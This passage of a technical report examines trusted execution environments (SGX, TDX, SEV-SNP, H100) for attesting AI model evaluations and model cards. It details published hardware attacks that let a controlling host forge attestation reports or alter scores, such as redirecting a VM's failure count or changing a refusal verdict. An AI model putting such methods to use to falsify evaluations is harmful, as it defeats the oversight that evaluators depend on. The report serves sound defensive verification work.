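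The replacement, Data Center Attestation Primitives (DCAP), uses ordinary certificates. *Supporting Intel SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025), which Intel first published in 2021, describes how it works. Each processor derives a certification key from a secret in its fuses, and Intel publishes a certificate for that key. A second Intel enclave uses the key to certify the quoting enclave's attestation key. Cloud companies can download the certificates in bulk, so an evaluator can check a quote without contacting Intel at the time.

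Verifiers still have to trust Intel. According to Johnson and colleagues, Intel keeps a copy of the secret fused into each processor from which its certification key derives. Anyone who obtained those copies could forge quotes. Another fused secret protects data that enclaves store on disk. Jesus G., of Intel's customer support, says the company removes every trace of that one after manufacture.

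Costan and Devadas also objected that the original SGX let Intel decide which enclaves a computer's owner could run. Later servers have Flexible Launch Control, which lets the owner choose who approves enclaves.

### The integrity tree and its removal

The tree of counters that guarded enclave memory in early SGX also limited its size. *TEEMon* (2020) puts the protected memory at about 128 MB on most processors, with about 94 MB left for applications. The smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 language model that is small by later standards, needs about half a gigabyte. An enclave could exceed the limit, but the operating system then had to keep moving encrypted pages in and out of protected memory.

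Intel removed the integrity tree from servers instead of enlarging it, which left only a small delay for encryption. Johnson and colleagues explain that each extra level of the tree multiplies the protected memory by eight, so going from 128 MB to 512 GB would have taken four more levels. Each level uses memory and can add another read to every access.

According to Intel's support pages, last reviewed in June 2026, SGX could protect at most 256 MB of memory before the third generation of Xeon Scalable server processors. That generation raised the maximum to 512 GB per processor, or 1 TB on a machine with two. Some fourth- and fifth-generation models support only 128 GB or 64 GB. Even 64 GB is enough for an eight-billion-parameter model, whose weights take up about 15 GB.

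The tree had also protected against software that reached enclave memory through a second address for the same location. Johnson and colleagues describe two replacements for this protection. Trusted firmware checks at start-up that no two protected addresses refer to the same location. The hardware also uses a spare bit beside each small block of memory to record whether protected code wrote the block. If ordinary software reads a protected block, it gets a fixed value. If an enclave reads a block that ordinary software has overwritten, the machine treats this as an attack and disables SGX.

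These checks do not stop an attacker with physical access to the memory wires. Intel (2026) lists what its current designs protect in a basic mode and in a mode that adds a short authentication code to each block. The table combines that list with Johnson and colleagues' list for the original SGX.

| Guarantee | Software attack, all versions | Physical attack, original SGX | Physical attack, current basic mode | Physical attack, current mode with authentication codes |
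|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Yes | Yes | Partial | Partial |
| Integrity | Yes | Yes | No | Partial |
| Freshness | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Confidentiality is only partial because the new encryption always turns the same data at the same address into the same ciphertext. Someone who watches the memory over time can therefore tell when a value recurs, although a single look reveals little. Intel's support page calls the larger memory "integrity-protected" without mentioning physical attacks, so a reader of that page alone would expect stronger protection than the technical paper describes.

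The change made SGX usable for AI workloads but removed a protection that evaluators need when the company under test owns the machine. Chuang, Seto and colleagues demonstrated this risk in *TEE.fail* by extracting an attestation key from a fully patched server with an interposer, a small circuit placed between the processor and the memory.

### Foreshadow, Plundervolt and Downfall

Researchers have also broken SGX with software alone. The early attack that did the most damage to attestation was *Foreshadow*, which Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues made public in August 2018. It exploited a flaw in speculative execution, in which a processor works ahead on a guess and discards the result if the guess was wrong. An attacker who could run software on the machine, even without administrator rights, could read an enclave's unencrypted data from the processor's cache.

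The loss of confidentiality also broke attestation. Van Bulck and colleagues extracted keys from Intel's own quoting enclave and used them to sign false reports. They wrote that the stolen keys affected millions of devices. Under the group signature scheme, a quote did not identify the processor that had signed it, so one stolen key cast doubt on every quote from that group. The flaw affected the SGX processors then on sale. Intel updated the microcode, the low-level instructions inside a processor, and replaced the attestation keys.

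Plundervolt, from 2019, broke the integrity of enclave computation. An attacker with administrator rights could lower the processor's voltage until an enclave made arithmetic errors. Memory encryption does not help, because the errors occur inside the processor. Plundervolt used these errors to recover secret keys from demonstration enclaves, but did not report stealing Intel's attestation keys. The flaw mainly affected desktop and laptop processors from the sixth generation onwards and some small-server models. Intel issued firmware and microcode updates that let owners lock the voltage controls, and attestation could then show whether a machine had the fix.

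The 2023 Downfall attack also broke confidentiality. A program could read data that other programs on the same processor core, including enclaves, had left in internal storage. The attack affected sixth- to eleventh-generation Intel Core processors and related server processors, including the third-generation Xeons that had introduced large enclaves. Intel blocked the leak with a microcode update that slowed some programs. The quoting enclave ran on the affected processors too, so a cautious verifier had to treat attestation keys on unpatched machines as exposed.

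A 2026 essay on the security blog Unmitigated Risk attributes this record to cloud companies putting SGX on machines that many customers share, when Intel had designed it for desktop uses such as copy protection. That change explains why leaks between programs on one processor became more serious, but it does not explain Plundervolt, an attack by the machine's own administrator, whom SGX was supposed to resist from the start.

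Intel restores trust after such flaws through TCB recovery. A processor derives its certification key from its fused secret and its microcode version. After an update, it derives a new key that the old microcode cannot produce, and Intel certifies the new key. Intel also publishes revocation lists and a record of which versions are current. A stolen old key can still sign, but its certificate shows the old version, so a verifier that checks the version against Intel's record rejects the signature.

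The weak point is the period before verifiers stop accepting the old version. American Technion Society's *Researchers Break Through Intel SGX* (2018) reports that Intel learned of Foreshadow in January 2018, seven months before the public did. Unmitigated Risk cites a 2022 study, SGX.Fail, which found that vulnerable machines still counted as trusted months after researchers disclosed the flaws.

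A newly discovered flaw can also cast doubt on old test results. Suppose a developer publishes an attested safety score in March, and in August researchers reveal a flaw that exposes attestation keys. A patch protects later scores, but the March signature could have come from a stolen key. If a public log recorded the score in March, that at least rules out a forgery made after the announcement. Otherwise, the evaluator has to run the test again on a patched machine.

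TCB recovery also cannot replace secrets stored in the processor's fuses. Unmitigated Risk reports that in March 2026 a researcher, Ermolov, extracted a root key from Gemini Lake, a line of low-cost Intel processors, and that no patch can fix this. The essay does not report the same extraction from server processors.

### From an enclave to a whole virtual machine

Intel dropped SGX from its consumer processors in 2021, starting with the eleventh and twelfth Core generations. It is still available on servers, and Intel's support pages list it for the current Xeon 6 and 6+ lines. Intel now supports only certificate-based attestation for SGX. It expects to stop updating the Windows versions of its SGX software by the end of 2026, with no change to the Linux versions.

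TDX runs a whole operating system inside a confidential VM, which Intel calls a trust domain. The hypervisor still assigns memory and processor time, but it has to go through the TDX module, Intel software that runs in a special processor mode. Each trust domain has its own encryption key, whereas all SGX enclaves on a machine share one. The hardware marks every block of memory that belongs to a trust domain, and if the hypervisor tries to read one, it gets a fixed pattern instead of the ciphertext.

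TDX attestation works as it does in SGX, with an SGX quoting enclave turning a local report into a quote, except that the TDX module takes the launch measurement. Chuang and colleagues note that both designs depend on the same Intel certification enclave. If an attacker obtains that enclave's key, neither SGX nor TDX quotes from that machine can be trusted.

The main advantage of TDX is that existing software runs without changes, but its TCB is larger. An evaluator using a small enclave might have to review only the scoring code and a few libraries. With TDX, the evaluator also has to trust the virtual machine's firmware, kernel, drivers and system services, along with the TDX module. The WhatsApp audit found serious flaws in this layer, in start-up settings and hardware description tables, although that service ran on AMD's processors.

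For AI, SGX and TDX differ less in practice than their designs suggest. Few people would rewrite a machine learning library to fit a small SGX enclave, so researchers often put the whole library inside, along with Python and a substitute for parts of the operating system. TDX also works with protected GPUs, which large models need.

TDX does not remove side channels. Unmitigated Risk describes TDXRay, a 2026 attack in which the host reconstructs users' prompts to a language model word for word from the model's pattern of cache use, without breaking the encryption. A host could presumably recover secret test questions in the same way. Intel acknowledges in its paper that one of its hardware protections can make such observations more precise, and refers programmers to its guidance on writing code that resists them.

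### Laminator and verifiable model cards

Companies often publish an AI model with a model card, a short document that gives the model's intended use, training data and test scores. Readers have to trust the developer that the card is accurate. Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024) built Laminator, a system that uses SGX to back such claims with attestation. They call the documents property cards, a term that covers cards for models, datasets and single answers.

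Laminator has four enclaves. One computes statistics about a dataset, such as the share of women in it. The others train a model, score a model on a test set, and produce individual answers. Each enclave runs a short Python script that hashes the inputs, does the work, and hashes the output. Slightly simplified, the enclaves sign these statements, where h is a hash function:

```
dataset:   sign(statistic, h(training data))
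training:  sign(h(model), h(design), h(training data), h(settings))
scoring:   sign(h(model), h(test data), score)
answer:    sign(h(model), h(question), h(answer))
```

A reader can link the statements by matching their hashes. If an answer includes a model's hash, the scoring statement with that hash shows how well the model performed, and the training statement shows which data it was trained on. A hash does not show whether a test set is any good, so Laminator also accepts signed certificates in which outside organisations vouch for a dataset.

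Laminator avoids the swapped-weights problem by hashing each input file as it copies the file into protected memory, then using only that copy. The launch measurement covers the Python script, the machine learning library and all other program files. The script puts a hash of its output into the report, and the quoting enclave signs the report.

The verifier has a list of approved launch measurements and the claims each enclave may make. For example, an enclave that computes accuracy cannot make a valid claim about training data. After checking the quotes, the verifier merges the approved claims into one card in a format that existing model cards use. In the prototype, the list is built into the verifier, so users have to trust whoever wrote it.

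Duddu and colleagues tested Laminator on census records, photographs of faces and film reviews, using six models with about 12,000 to 15 million parameters. Hashing and attestation added at most 0.32% to training time and 0.35% to scoring time. For dataset statistics, they added between 0.4% and about 2%.

The relative overhead was much higher for single answers. Attestation took about 30 milliseconds, while the smallest model took less than one millisecond to load its input, answer and store the result. The total overhead ranged from 40% to 3,955%. The paper also tests a faster method, in which the enclave creates a signing key, has the hardware attest it once, and signs each answer with it. This reduced the overhead to about 17% to 117%. The paper lists the range as 0.17% to 1.17%, but these figures are ratios, not percentages, since 0.88 milliseconds of extra work on a baseline of 0.75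 milliseconds is 117%. Much of the remaining overhead comes from hashing the model again for every answer, which an enclave could avoid by keeping the model in memory.

These figures leave out the time SGX itself adds, because the baseline also ran in an enclave. In an earlier report on the project, *Machine Learning Property Attestations using TEEs*, Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024) measured more than 30 seconds just to start the enclave and Python. Computation on an ordinary processor is also slow. Training a film-review model with two million parameters took about 59 hours, so this version could not have handled a modern language model.

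### Attested cards for language models

*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) moved the approach to TDX with an NVIDIA H100 GPU. Three of Laminator's four authors also worked on it. It covers fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), compression, test scores and whole chat sessions, and adds the GPU's attestation to each signed statement.

Large training sets created a new difficulty. They often stay on disk, and the training program reads records in random order, so a malicious host could change a record between the initial hash and its use. The system therefore hashes each record as it reads it. An ordinary chain of hashes would give a different result for every reading order, so the researchers used a multiset hash, which multiplies the hashes of the records:

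H = h(record 1, 1) × h(record 2, 2) × ... × h(record n, n)

Multiplying the hashes modulo a large prime keeps the product at a fixed size. Because the order of multiplication does not matter, the product is the same however the program shuffles the data. Each hash covers both the record's contents and its position. If the program requests record 3 and the host supplies record 7, the product includes h(record 7, 3) and no longer matches.

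Chantasantitam and colleagues tested language models with up to eight billion parameters. They report overheads below 11% for common operations, but they calculated most of their percentages as shares of total running time. To make the two systems comparable, the table gives extra time relative to the baseline, recalculated from their timings.

| Task | Laminator, small models on SGX | Language models on TDX and H100, data in memory | Language models on TDX and H100, data on disk |
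|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset statistics | 0.4% to 2% | 0.02% | 74% |
| Training | Up to 0.32% | 0.01% | 6% |
| Scoring on a test set | Up to 0.35% | 1% to 3% | 8% to 13% |

The scoring figures for language models come from MMLU, a large multiple-choice test. With the test questions in memory, Llama 3.1 8B took 7.93 minutes instead of 7.73. Test questions take up little space, so an evaluator can usually keep them in memory, and the lower range therefore applies to most evaluations.

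A single attested answer from the same model took 43 seconds instead of 15, mainly because the system had to hash all the model's weights. Over a session of 50 questions, the increase in time fell to 13%.

The researchers also checked their protocol with Tamarin, a program that searches security protocols for logical flaws. They confirmed that a host cannot forge or replay a statement without detection, provided the hardware works as promised. Their threat model excludes physical attacks and leaves side channels to other defences, which is a serious limitation for property cards when the developer owns the machine.

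Attested cards also prove less about safety than a reader might assume. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to guardrails, programs that check an AI system's inputs and outputs for harmful content. They used Amazon's TEE, Nitro Enclaves, to prove that a particular open-source guardrail ran before the system replied. In simulated attacks, the verifier detected every change to the guardrail's code, the attestation or the reply.

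The guardrail itself was much less reliable. It caught only 54% of the unsafe examples in the researchers' test, and a malicious developer could study its public code for ways around it. Jin and colleagues therefore warn developers not to advertise that such a proof establishes safety.

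## AMD SEV-SNP

AMD offered protection for whole virtual machines years before Intel's TDX. It reached SEV-SNP in three steps, each further restricting what the hypervisor could do.

### From SEV to SEV-SNP

AMD introduced Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV) in 2016. It gives each virtual machine its own encryption key. As Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde explain in *BREAKFAST*, the memory controller encrypts the machine's data on the way to main memory and decrypts it on the way back.

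SEV did not encrypt registers, the small stores inside the processor that hold the values it is working on. A hypervisor regularly pauses each virtual machine to run others, and under SEV it could read the paused machine's register values, which might include part of an encryption key. It could also change a value before resuming the machine. In 2017 AMD described SEV-ES (Encrypted State), in which the processor saves the registers in the virtual machine's encrypted memory.

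The hypervisor could still tamper with memory it could not read by overwriting a page with junk, restoring an old copy, or changing which physical page the virtual machine reached at a given address. Giersfeld and colleagues cite seven papers that attacked SEV and SEV-ES through design flaws, including poor protection of the tables that map these addresses. SEV-SNP (Secure Nested Paging), from 2020, adds a table that ties every protected page to one owner and one address. AMD's EPYC server processors have supported it since the 7003 series, which uses the Zen 3 design. The 8004 and 9004 series use Zen 4, and the 9005 series uses Zen 5.

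### How the reverse map table blocks an access

AMD calls this table the reverse map table. Suppose a confidential VM runs an evaluation and keeps its count of failed test questions at address 0x5000 (the prefix 0x marks a number in base 16). The VM also has a page of zeros at address 0x6000. The two pages sit in physical memory next to one that belongs to the hypervisor:

| Physical page | Owner | Address the owner uses | Contents |
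|---|---|---|---|
| 0x9A000 | Evaluation VM | 0x5000 | Count of failures |
| 0x9B000 | Evaluation VM | 0x6000 | Zeros |
| 0x9C000 | Hypervisor | None recorded | Hypervisor's data |

The reverse map table holds the owner and the address. The hypervisor keeps a separate table that translates the VM's addresses into physical ones. To hide the failures, it edits that translation so that 0x5000 leads to the page of zeros. The VM then tries to read its count:

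1. The processor looks up 0x5000 in the hypervisor's table and gets physical page 0x9B000.
2. It finds the reverse map entry for 0x9B000. The evaluation VM owns the page, so the ownership check passes.
3. It compares the address in the entry, 0x6000, with the address the VM used, 0x5000. They differ.
4. It raises a fault, and the VM never receives the zeros.

The trick would have worked under SEV-ES, because the VM had written the zeros to that physical page with its own key. They would have decrypted correctly, and the count would have been zero.

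A hypervisor needs to reassign pages to move memory between virtual machines. AMD's white paper explains how SEV-SNP prevents it from using this power to swap pages secretly. Reassigning a page clears a flag in the page's entry, and the VM must accept the page by running an instruction that sets the flag again before it can use the page. If the VM accepts each address only once, it will detect a swap. The VM's kernel has to track which addresses it has accepted, so this protection depends on the customer's software as well as AMD's chip.

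Disks, network cards and GPUs reach memory through a separate unit that manages device access (the IOMMU). The IOMMU checks the same table and blocks devices from any page that does not belong to the hypervisor.

### The security co-processor

A separate processor on the same chip sets up the reverse map table. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) describes this processor as a small Arm core with its own memory, running firmware that AMD signs. It starts before the main processor cores, and it also creates confidential VMs, moves their encrypted pages and signs attestation reports. The hypervisor can request these operations but cannot perform them itself.

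AMD ranks the components on the chip by privilege, from 0 (highest) to 7. The co-processor is at level 0 and the hypervisor is at level 7. Anyone who can misdirect the co-processor therefore gains access that no other component could provide.

When the hypervisor starts a confidential VM, the co-processor hashes the initial memory into a 48-byte launch digest, AMD's name for the launch measurement. It also records the guest policy, a group of settings that stay fixed for the life of the VM. They include whether the host may use debugging commands to read and write the VM's memory, and whether the VM may run on processor cores that handle two threads at once.

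The co-processor stores the digest and the policy on a page of main memory called the guest context page. It encrypts this page with a key that only it holds, and the reverse map table guards the page against changes. An attacker who can alter the page can change what the co-processor later signs.

### The attestation report and its key

A program inside the VM can ask the co-processor for a signed report at any time. Its main fields are:

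| Field | Contents | What the verifier does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Launch digest | Hash of the VM's initial memory | Compares it with a known-good value |
| Guest policy | The switches set at launch | Rejects a VM that allows debugging |
| Privilege level | The level, inside the VM, of the software that requested the report | Checks that it is the expected one |
| Report data | 64 bytes supplied by the program | Looks for its challenge and the hash of the program's key |
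| Chip identity | A number unique to the processor | Finds the right certificate |
| Firmware versions | Separate numbers for the co-processor's bootloader, its operating system, the SEV firmware and the microcode | Rejects versions with known flaws |
| Platform information | Settings of the whole machine | Checks, for example, whether cores run two threads |

The report gives the firmware versions from when the VM started and from when the report was signed. A verifier should check both, because the owner can update some firmware while VMs are running, and a VM that started under a flawed version may already have been attacked.

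AMD also uses the report to show whether a machine has certain fixes. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes a flaw that could let someone with physical access run their own code on the co-processor. AMD considered the attack outside its threat model but fixed it anyway, and one bit of the platform information shows whether a machine has the fix.

According to *Formal Security Analysis of the AMD SEV-SNP* (2024), SEV-SNP is hard to analyse because it has many guest policies and features, most with several variants, and an intricate system of keys. This complexity makes it difficult to tell whether an attacker could gain something by using the interface in an unexpected way.

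The co-processor derives its signing key, which AMD calls the versioned chip endorsement key, from a secret unique to the chip and from the firmware version numbers. AMD issues a certificate for each combination of chip and versions. Firmware can derive the keys of older versions but not newer ones, so a machine with outdated firmware can't produce a report that passes as up to date, much as in Intel's TCB recovery.

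Some cloud providers replace the chip's own signing key with one that AMD issues to them and they load onto their machines. A report signed with the provider's key gives the verifier some evidence of who operates the machine, unlike a report signed with the chip's own key.

### Privilege levels inside the virtual machine

SEV-SNP can also divide a confidential VM into four privilege levels, numbered 0 to 3. These are separate from the levels AMD assigns to components of the chip. The reverse map table records which levels may read, write or execute each page, and software at level 0 sets the permissions for the others.

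This could help an evaluator who lets a model write and run its own programs. The scoring code could run at level 0 and the model's programs, with their own operating system, at level 2. A program that took over that operating system still could not change the scores. The evaluator would need extra software at level 0 to manage the separation and have to include it in the review.

A cloud provider may also put its own software at level 0, where it can read everything the customer runs at a less privileged level.

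### Ciphertext Hiding

On the older chips, the hypervisor cannot write to a confidential VM's pages but can read their ciphertext. As with Intel's current memory encryption, this reveals when a value at a given address recurs. If the evaluation VM kept the latest verdict, pass or fail, at a fixed address and nothing else in that block of memory changed, the hypervisor would see only two ciphertexts there and could count how often each appeared.

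Programmers cannot easily avoid the problem. Software that takes the same time for every secret leaks nothing through timing, but its stored values still change in memory. In 2021 researchers used ciphertext patterns to defeat encryption software written this way. *Heracles* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2025) went further by exploiting the hypervisor's ability to move encrypted pages. The same data have a different ciphertext at a new address, so moving a page gives an attacker more ciphertext from which to work out the data.

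With Ciphertext Hiding, an option on the 9005 series, a hypervisor that reads a confidential VM's page gets a fixed value instead of the ciphertext, as it does under Intel's TDX. The machine's owner has to turn the option on, but a customer can require it in the guest policy, and the VM then won't start without it. Ciphertext Hiding does not affect what the co-processor can do with a VM's memory. This limitation became important in 2026.

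### StackWarp

Researchers published at least six attacks on SEV-SNP in 2026 that a hostile host could carry out without opening the machine.

| Flaw | What the attacker must control | AMD's first fix | Public disclosure | Attestation reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackWarp | Hypervisor | June 2025 | 15 January 2026 | Stayed valid |
| Fabricked | Hypervisor and start-up firmware | 26 November 2025 | 14 April 2026 | Forged |
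| BREAKFAST | Hypervisor, with a device such as a GPU | 26 November 2025 | 12 May 2026 | Forged |
| Staleus | Hypervisor | 26 November 2025 | 9 June 2026 | Forged |
| Mior | Hypervisor, start-up firmware and a device such as a GPU | 12 August 2026 | November 2026 | Forged |
| Skyfall | Hypervisor | 12 August 2026 | November 2026 | Stayed valid |

*StackWarp* (Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues, 2026) showed that a hypervisor could break the integrity of a running confidential VM by shifting its stack pointer, when the VM shared a processor core with a thread the attacker controlled. The stack is an area of memory where a program keeps intermediate results and the addresses to return to after each function. The processor uses the stack pointer to track the top of the stack.

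The researchers recovered a private encryption key, logged in without a valid password, and gained full administrator rights in two ways. An attacker could also change the values that functions return, according to *StackWarp* (Theobald, 2026), a statement from the researchers' institute, the CISPA Helmholtz Center in Germany. In an evaluation, one such value might be the verdict on whether the model refused a request. The launch digest would still be correct because the attack changes nothing that the VM loaded at the start. The hardware would therefore sign a valid report for a program that was no longer behaving as written.

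Zhang and colleagues list Zen 1 to Zen 5 as affected, but AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* lists the EPYC 7001 and 7002 series, which use Zen 1 and Zen 2, as unaffected. Both can be right, because Zen 1 and Zen 2 contain the faulty mechanism but do not support SEV-SNP, so they have no SEV-SNP guests to attack.

AMD and the researchers disagree more about severity. AMD scored the flaw, CVE-2025-29943, at 3.2 out of 10 on one standard scale and 4.6 on its successor, while Zhang and colleagues wrote that it fully breaks integrity. Part of the gap arises because both scales lower the score when an attacker needs administrator rights. This deduction makes little sense for confidential computing, where the administrator is the expected attacker. But AMD also rated the effect on integrity as low, which is hard to reconcile with a complete takeover of the VM.

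AMD fixed the flaw with microcode, which server owners can also get as part of a larger firmware update. A verifier who required a guest policy forbidding two threads per core would have been safe even before the fix. That policy reduces processor speed somewhat, though probably not by much in an evaluation that runs mostly on a GPU.

### Fabricked, BREAKFAST and Staleus

The next three attacks came from researchers at ETH Zurich. All three misled the co-processor through the Infinity Fabric, the network inside the chip that connects processor cores, memory and devices.

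This network needs new settings each time a server starts, because motherboards and plugged-in devices differ. The co-processor sets the routes to main memory, and the UEFI, start-up firmware from the motherboard's maker, sets the routes to devices. AMD does not treat the UEFI as trusted, so the co-processor is supposed to prevent anyone from misusing those settings.

The Fabricked attack defeated that safeguard. Schlüter and colleagues found that when a route to a device overlapped a route to memory, the device route took precedence. Malicious start-up firmware could therefore divert some of the co-processor's writes as it set up the reverse map table. The co-processor continued as if the table were complete, and the hypervisor could then read and change a confidential VM's memory. The researchers also switched on debugging in a running VM and forged attestation reports.

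The attack requires control of the hypervisor and the UEFI but no physical access, and it worked every time, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections*. A company that tests its own model on its own server has that access, so it could run a scoring program that passes everything and attach a genuine signature to the launch digest of a legitimate one.

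AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) identifies the flaw as CVE-2025-54510. Its description mentions only some Zen 5 products and a loss of integrity, but its table of fixes covers the EPYC 7003, 8004, 9004 and 9005 series, which include every generation that supports SEV-SNP. It is safer for a verifier to rely on the table.

BREAKFAST needed no altered start-up firmware. It is a confused deputy attack, which tricks a highly privileged component into acting for a less privileged one. The hypervisor could not write to certain control settings inside the chip, but the co-processor could, so Giersfeld and colleagues got the co-processor to change them during what looked like a routine memory operation. They then switched off the checks that keep devices out of confidential VMs.

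In tests on Zen 4 and Zen 5 processors, the attack again forged reports and turned on debugging. Turning on debugging eventually succeeded in all 100,000 trials and took 3.2 milliseconds on average. The attack is hard to detect and requires no knowledge of the software in the VM.

AMD (2026) assigned two identifiers to the underlying flaws. CVE-2025-61972 scored 8.5 out of 10, and AMD warned that it might let an attacker run code on the co-processor. CVE-2025-61971, which scored 5.9, also affects the older 7003 series. AMD fixed both in the same firmware packages as Fabricked.

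The Staleus attack made the co-processor work with outdated data. Processor cores keep recently used data in caches, so main memory may not yet hold the latest value, and components normally check the caches first. The hypervisor could change a setting that made the co-processor skip this check. According to *Staleus* (2026), on the website of the ETH Zurich group XCA, the researchers used this to alter the guest context page. They could then forge the contents of reports, turn on debugging, and read and write the VM's memory.

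AMD and the researchers disagree about how hard this attack is to carry out. AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* gives the flaw, CVE-2025-54509, a score of 4.0 and states that an attack depends on precise timing. XCA reports a 100% success rate on one Zen 4 and one Zen 5 processor. A timing requirement offers little protection if the attacker can meet it every time. AMD lists the Zen 4 and Zen 5 EPYC series as affected and released the fix in the same packages as its fixes for the other two attacks.

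### Mior and Skyfall

Two more attacks became public in November 2026. XCA's *Mior* (2026) again corrupts the network's routes, this time so that the co-processor reads and writes a device the attacker controls instead of main memory. The device returns the values the co-processor expects, so the co-processor's start-up checks succeed even though part of the reverse map table is missing.

The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that researchers could read and change a VM's memory in all 1,000 attempts. In another test, they made a malicious VM's reports show the launch digest of a harmless one. Both tests worked with Ciphertext Hiding turned on. The researchers tested only one processor, the Zen 5 EPYC 9135, but consider Zen 3 and Zen 4 potentially affected. For the tests, they had altered the server's start-up firmware, which an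 attacker can do under AMD's threat model.

Skyfall, an attack by researchers at ETH Zurich and Google, broke only confidentiality. It let a hypervisor recover data that a confidential VM had left in the processor's cache. The researchers obtained the VM's saved register values and a disk encryption key. To get the key, they modified the VM to pause at a convenient moment, but they believe a real attacker could reach the same point by running the VM one step at a time. If an evaluation program's signing key leaked this way, the host could sign any score, and the attestation report that authenticates the key would still be valid. *SKYFALL* gives the identifier CVE-2026-40671 and attributes the leak partly to gaps in AMD's fixes for a related group of flaws from 2025.

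AMD released new SEV firmware for Mior and new microcode for Skyfall in August. As of mid-November, the company planned to give server makers full firmware packages for Skyfall that month and for Mior in December. Server owners then have to wait for their manufacturer's version, so some machines will remain vulnerable for a while after the public announcement.

### Why the co-processor kept failing

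Fabricked, BREAKFAST, Staleus and Mior have different technical causes, and the researchers say that Mior is unrelated to the fix for Fabricked. But they share a design weakness. The co-processor enforces SEV-SNP's rules but reaches main memory through a network that untrusted software helps to configure. If its requests go to the wrong place or return old data, the co-processor can follow its instructions correctly and still leave the VM unprotected.

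SEV-SNP is especially vulnerable during start-up. The reverse map table protects memory, including its own, but there is no equivalent protection while the co-processor is still setting up the table. In October 2025, *RMPocalypse* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2025) exploited this gap to break SEV-SNP on all three generations of processors that support it. Fabricked and Mior later attacked the same stage by different means.

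Giersfeld and colleagues suggest several repairs. The co-processor could use lower privileges for routine requests, so that a misdirected one would do less harm. It could lock the address settings of internal components before any untrusted code runs, but it would also have to stop using those components' addresses for its own memory requests. The network could also refuse to send a device any request that the co-processor has marked as a request for memory. The researchers could not test these repairs because they cannot change the co-processor or the network. Mior suggests that removing one faulty route at a time is not enough.

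This record does not show that Intel's design is safer. Intel supplies signed software that checks the equivalent settings, whereas AMD lets the motherboard's firmware choose many of them and has the co-processor check the result. Schlüter and colleagues wanted to examine both companies' products, but gave up on Intel's because its checking mechanism is secret and undocumented. AMD has published much more, including source code for its SEV firmware, which made its flaws easier to find. XCA rules out Staleus on TDX because it does not rely on a co-processor of this kind, but nobody has shown that Intel's internal network resists similar attacks.

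### What a verifier should require

AMD's security bulletins give the minimum version numbers that a verifier should accept. AMD added the numbers for StackWarp six weeks after its disclosure. The table uses values from AMD's February 2026 revision for StackWarp and its May 2026 revisions for the other two.

| Processor series | StackWarp | Fabricked | BREAKFAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPYC 7003 | Microcode 0xDE, or 0x47 on the Milan-X models | SEV firmware 0x1D and mitigation bit 4 | SEV firmware 0x1D and mitigation bit 4 |
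| EPYC 8004 | No value given | SEV firmware 0x1C | Bootloader 0xC |
| EPYC 9004 | Microcode 0x56, 0x51 or 0x1B, depending on the model | SEV firmware 0x1C | Bootloader 0xC |
| EPYC 9005 | Microcode 0x51 or 0x4E, depending on the model | SEV firmware 0x5 | Co-processor operating system 0x2 |

The report also contains a mitigation bit, which shows that a particular fix is active. A verifier has to compare each number separately against the value for the right processor model. A 9005 machine with up-to-date SEV firmware could still have old microcode and be vulnerable to StackWarp. AMD revises its bulletins, so the verifier should fetch the current values instead of relying on a list copied once.

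AMD gives no minimum for Staleus, but the Staleus fix came in the same packages as the BREAKFAST fix, so the BREAKFAST minimums probably exclude machines without it. Fixing Mior and Skyfall requires the newer August releases, so a machine that meets every value in the table may still be vulnerable to both.

The verifier should reject reports that show old firmware versions, even if the signature is valid and the evaluation took place before anyone knew of the flaw. Intel could replace its attestation keys after researchers stole them, but AMD has no leaked key to revoke, because in the attacks that forged its reports, a genuine co-processor signed false contents. A forged report from a vulnerable machine can look the same as an accurate one, so the developer has to run the evaluation again on a machine with fixed firmware.

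A minimum firmware version gives no protection against a flaw that is still secret. AMD learned of Fabricked in August 2025 and released the first fix in November, but verifiers did not hear about it until April 2026. A verifier who had always required AMD's newest firmware, without waiting for a bulletin, would have been protected for the last four and a half months of that period. Before November, nothing in a report could have protected them. The Zen 4 processor in the Staleus tests had been on sale since November 2022, so machines of that generation may have been open to forgery for three years before the fix.

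People outside academia also find such flaws. In February 2026, AMD (2026) listed others found in audits by its own staff and outside firms. One might let a privileged attacker switch on a debugging interface on the chip. A government agency or criminal group that found such a flaw would have no reason to report it.

Requiring a minimum version does not protect against side channels or attacks on the memory bus. AMD's *Quality-of-Service Feature Side Channels* again leaves programmers to defend against side channels, and AMD's *SNPeek* takes a similar position on the leaks measured by a toolkit that tests what a confidential VM reveals to a hostile hypervisor. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) rules out a fix for a memory bus attack.

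An evaluator can reduce the remaining risk by choosing who operates the machine. Every attack in this group requires control of the hypervisor, and Fabricked and Mior also require altered start-up firmware. A developer controls the hypervisor on its own server, but normally not on one that the evaluator rents from an independent cloud company. The evaluator then has to trust that company not to help the developer and to keep intruders out of its hypervisor.

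## NVIDIA H100 confidential computing

A confidential VM protects a program only while it runs on the main processor. Large language models do most of their arithmetic on GPUs, and the host can read and change an ordinary GPU's memory. Even in a flawless confidential VM, an evaluation could therefore expose the model and the test questions once it used the GPU. NVIDIA's H100, part of the Hopper generation of chips, was the first commercial GPU with its own full TEE. NVIDIA released the software for it as early access in July 2023.

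### Why a GPU needs its own TEE

A confidential VM can encrypt data before handing it to a disk or network card, because these devices only store or transmit it. A GPU has to compute on the data, so the data and code must be in plaintext in its memory during computation, as Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) point out in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*. The host reaches an ordinary GPU over PCIe, the link between a server's processor and its plug-in devices, and administrators can use that link to read and change the GPU's memory and control registers.

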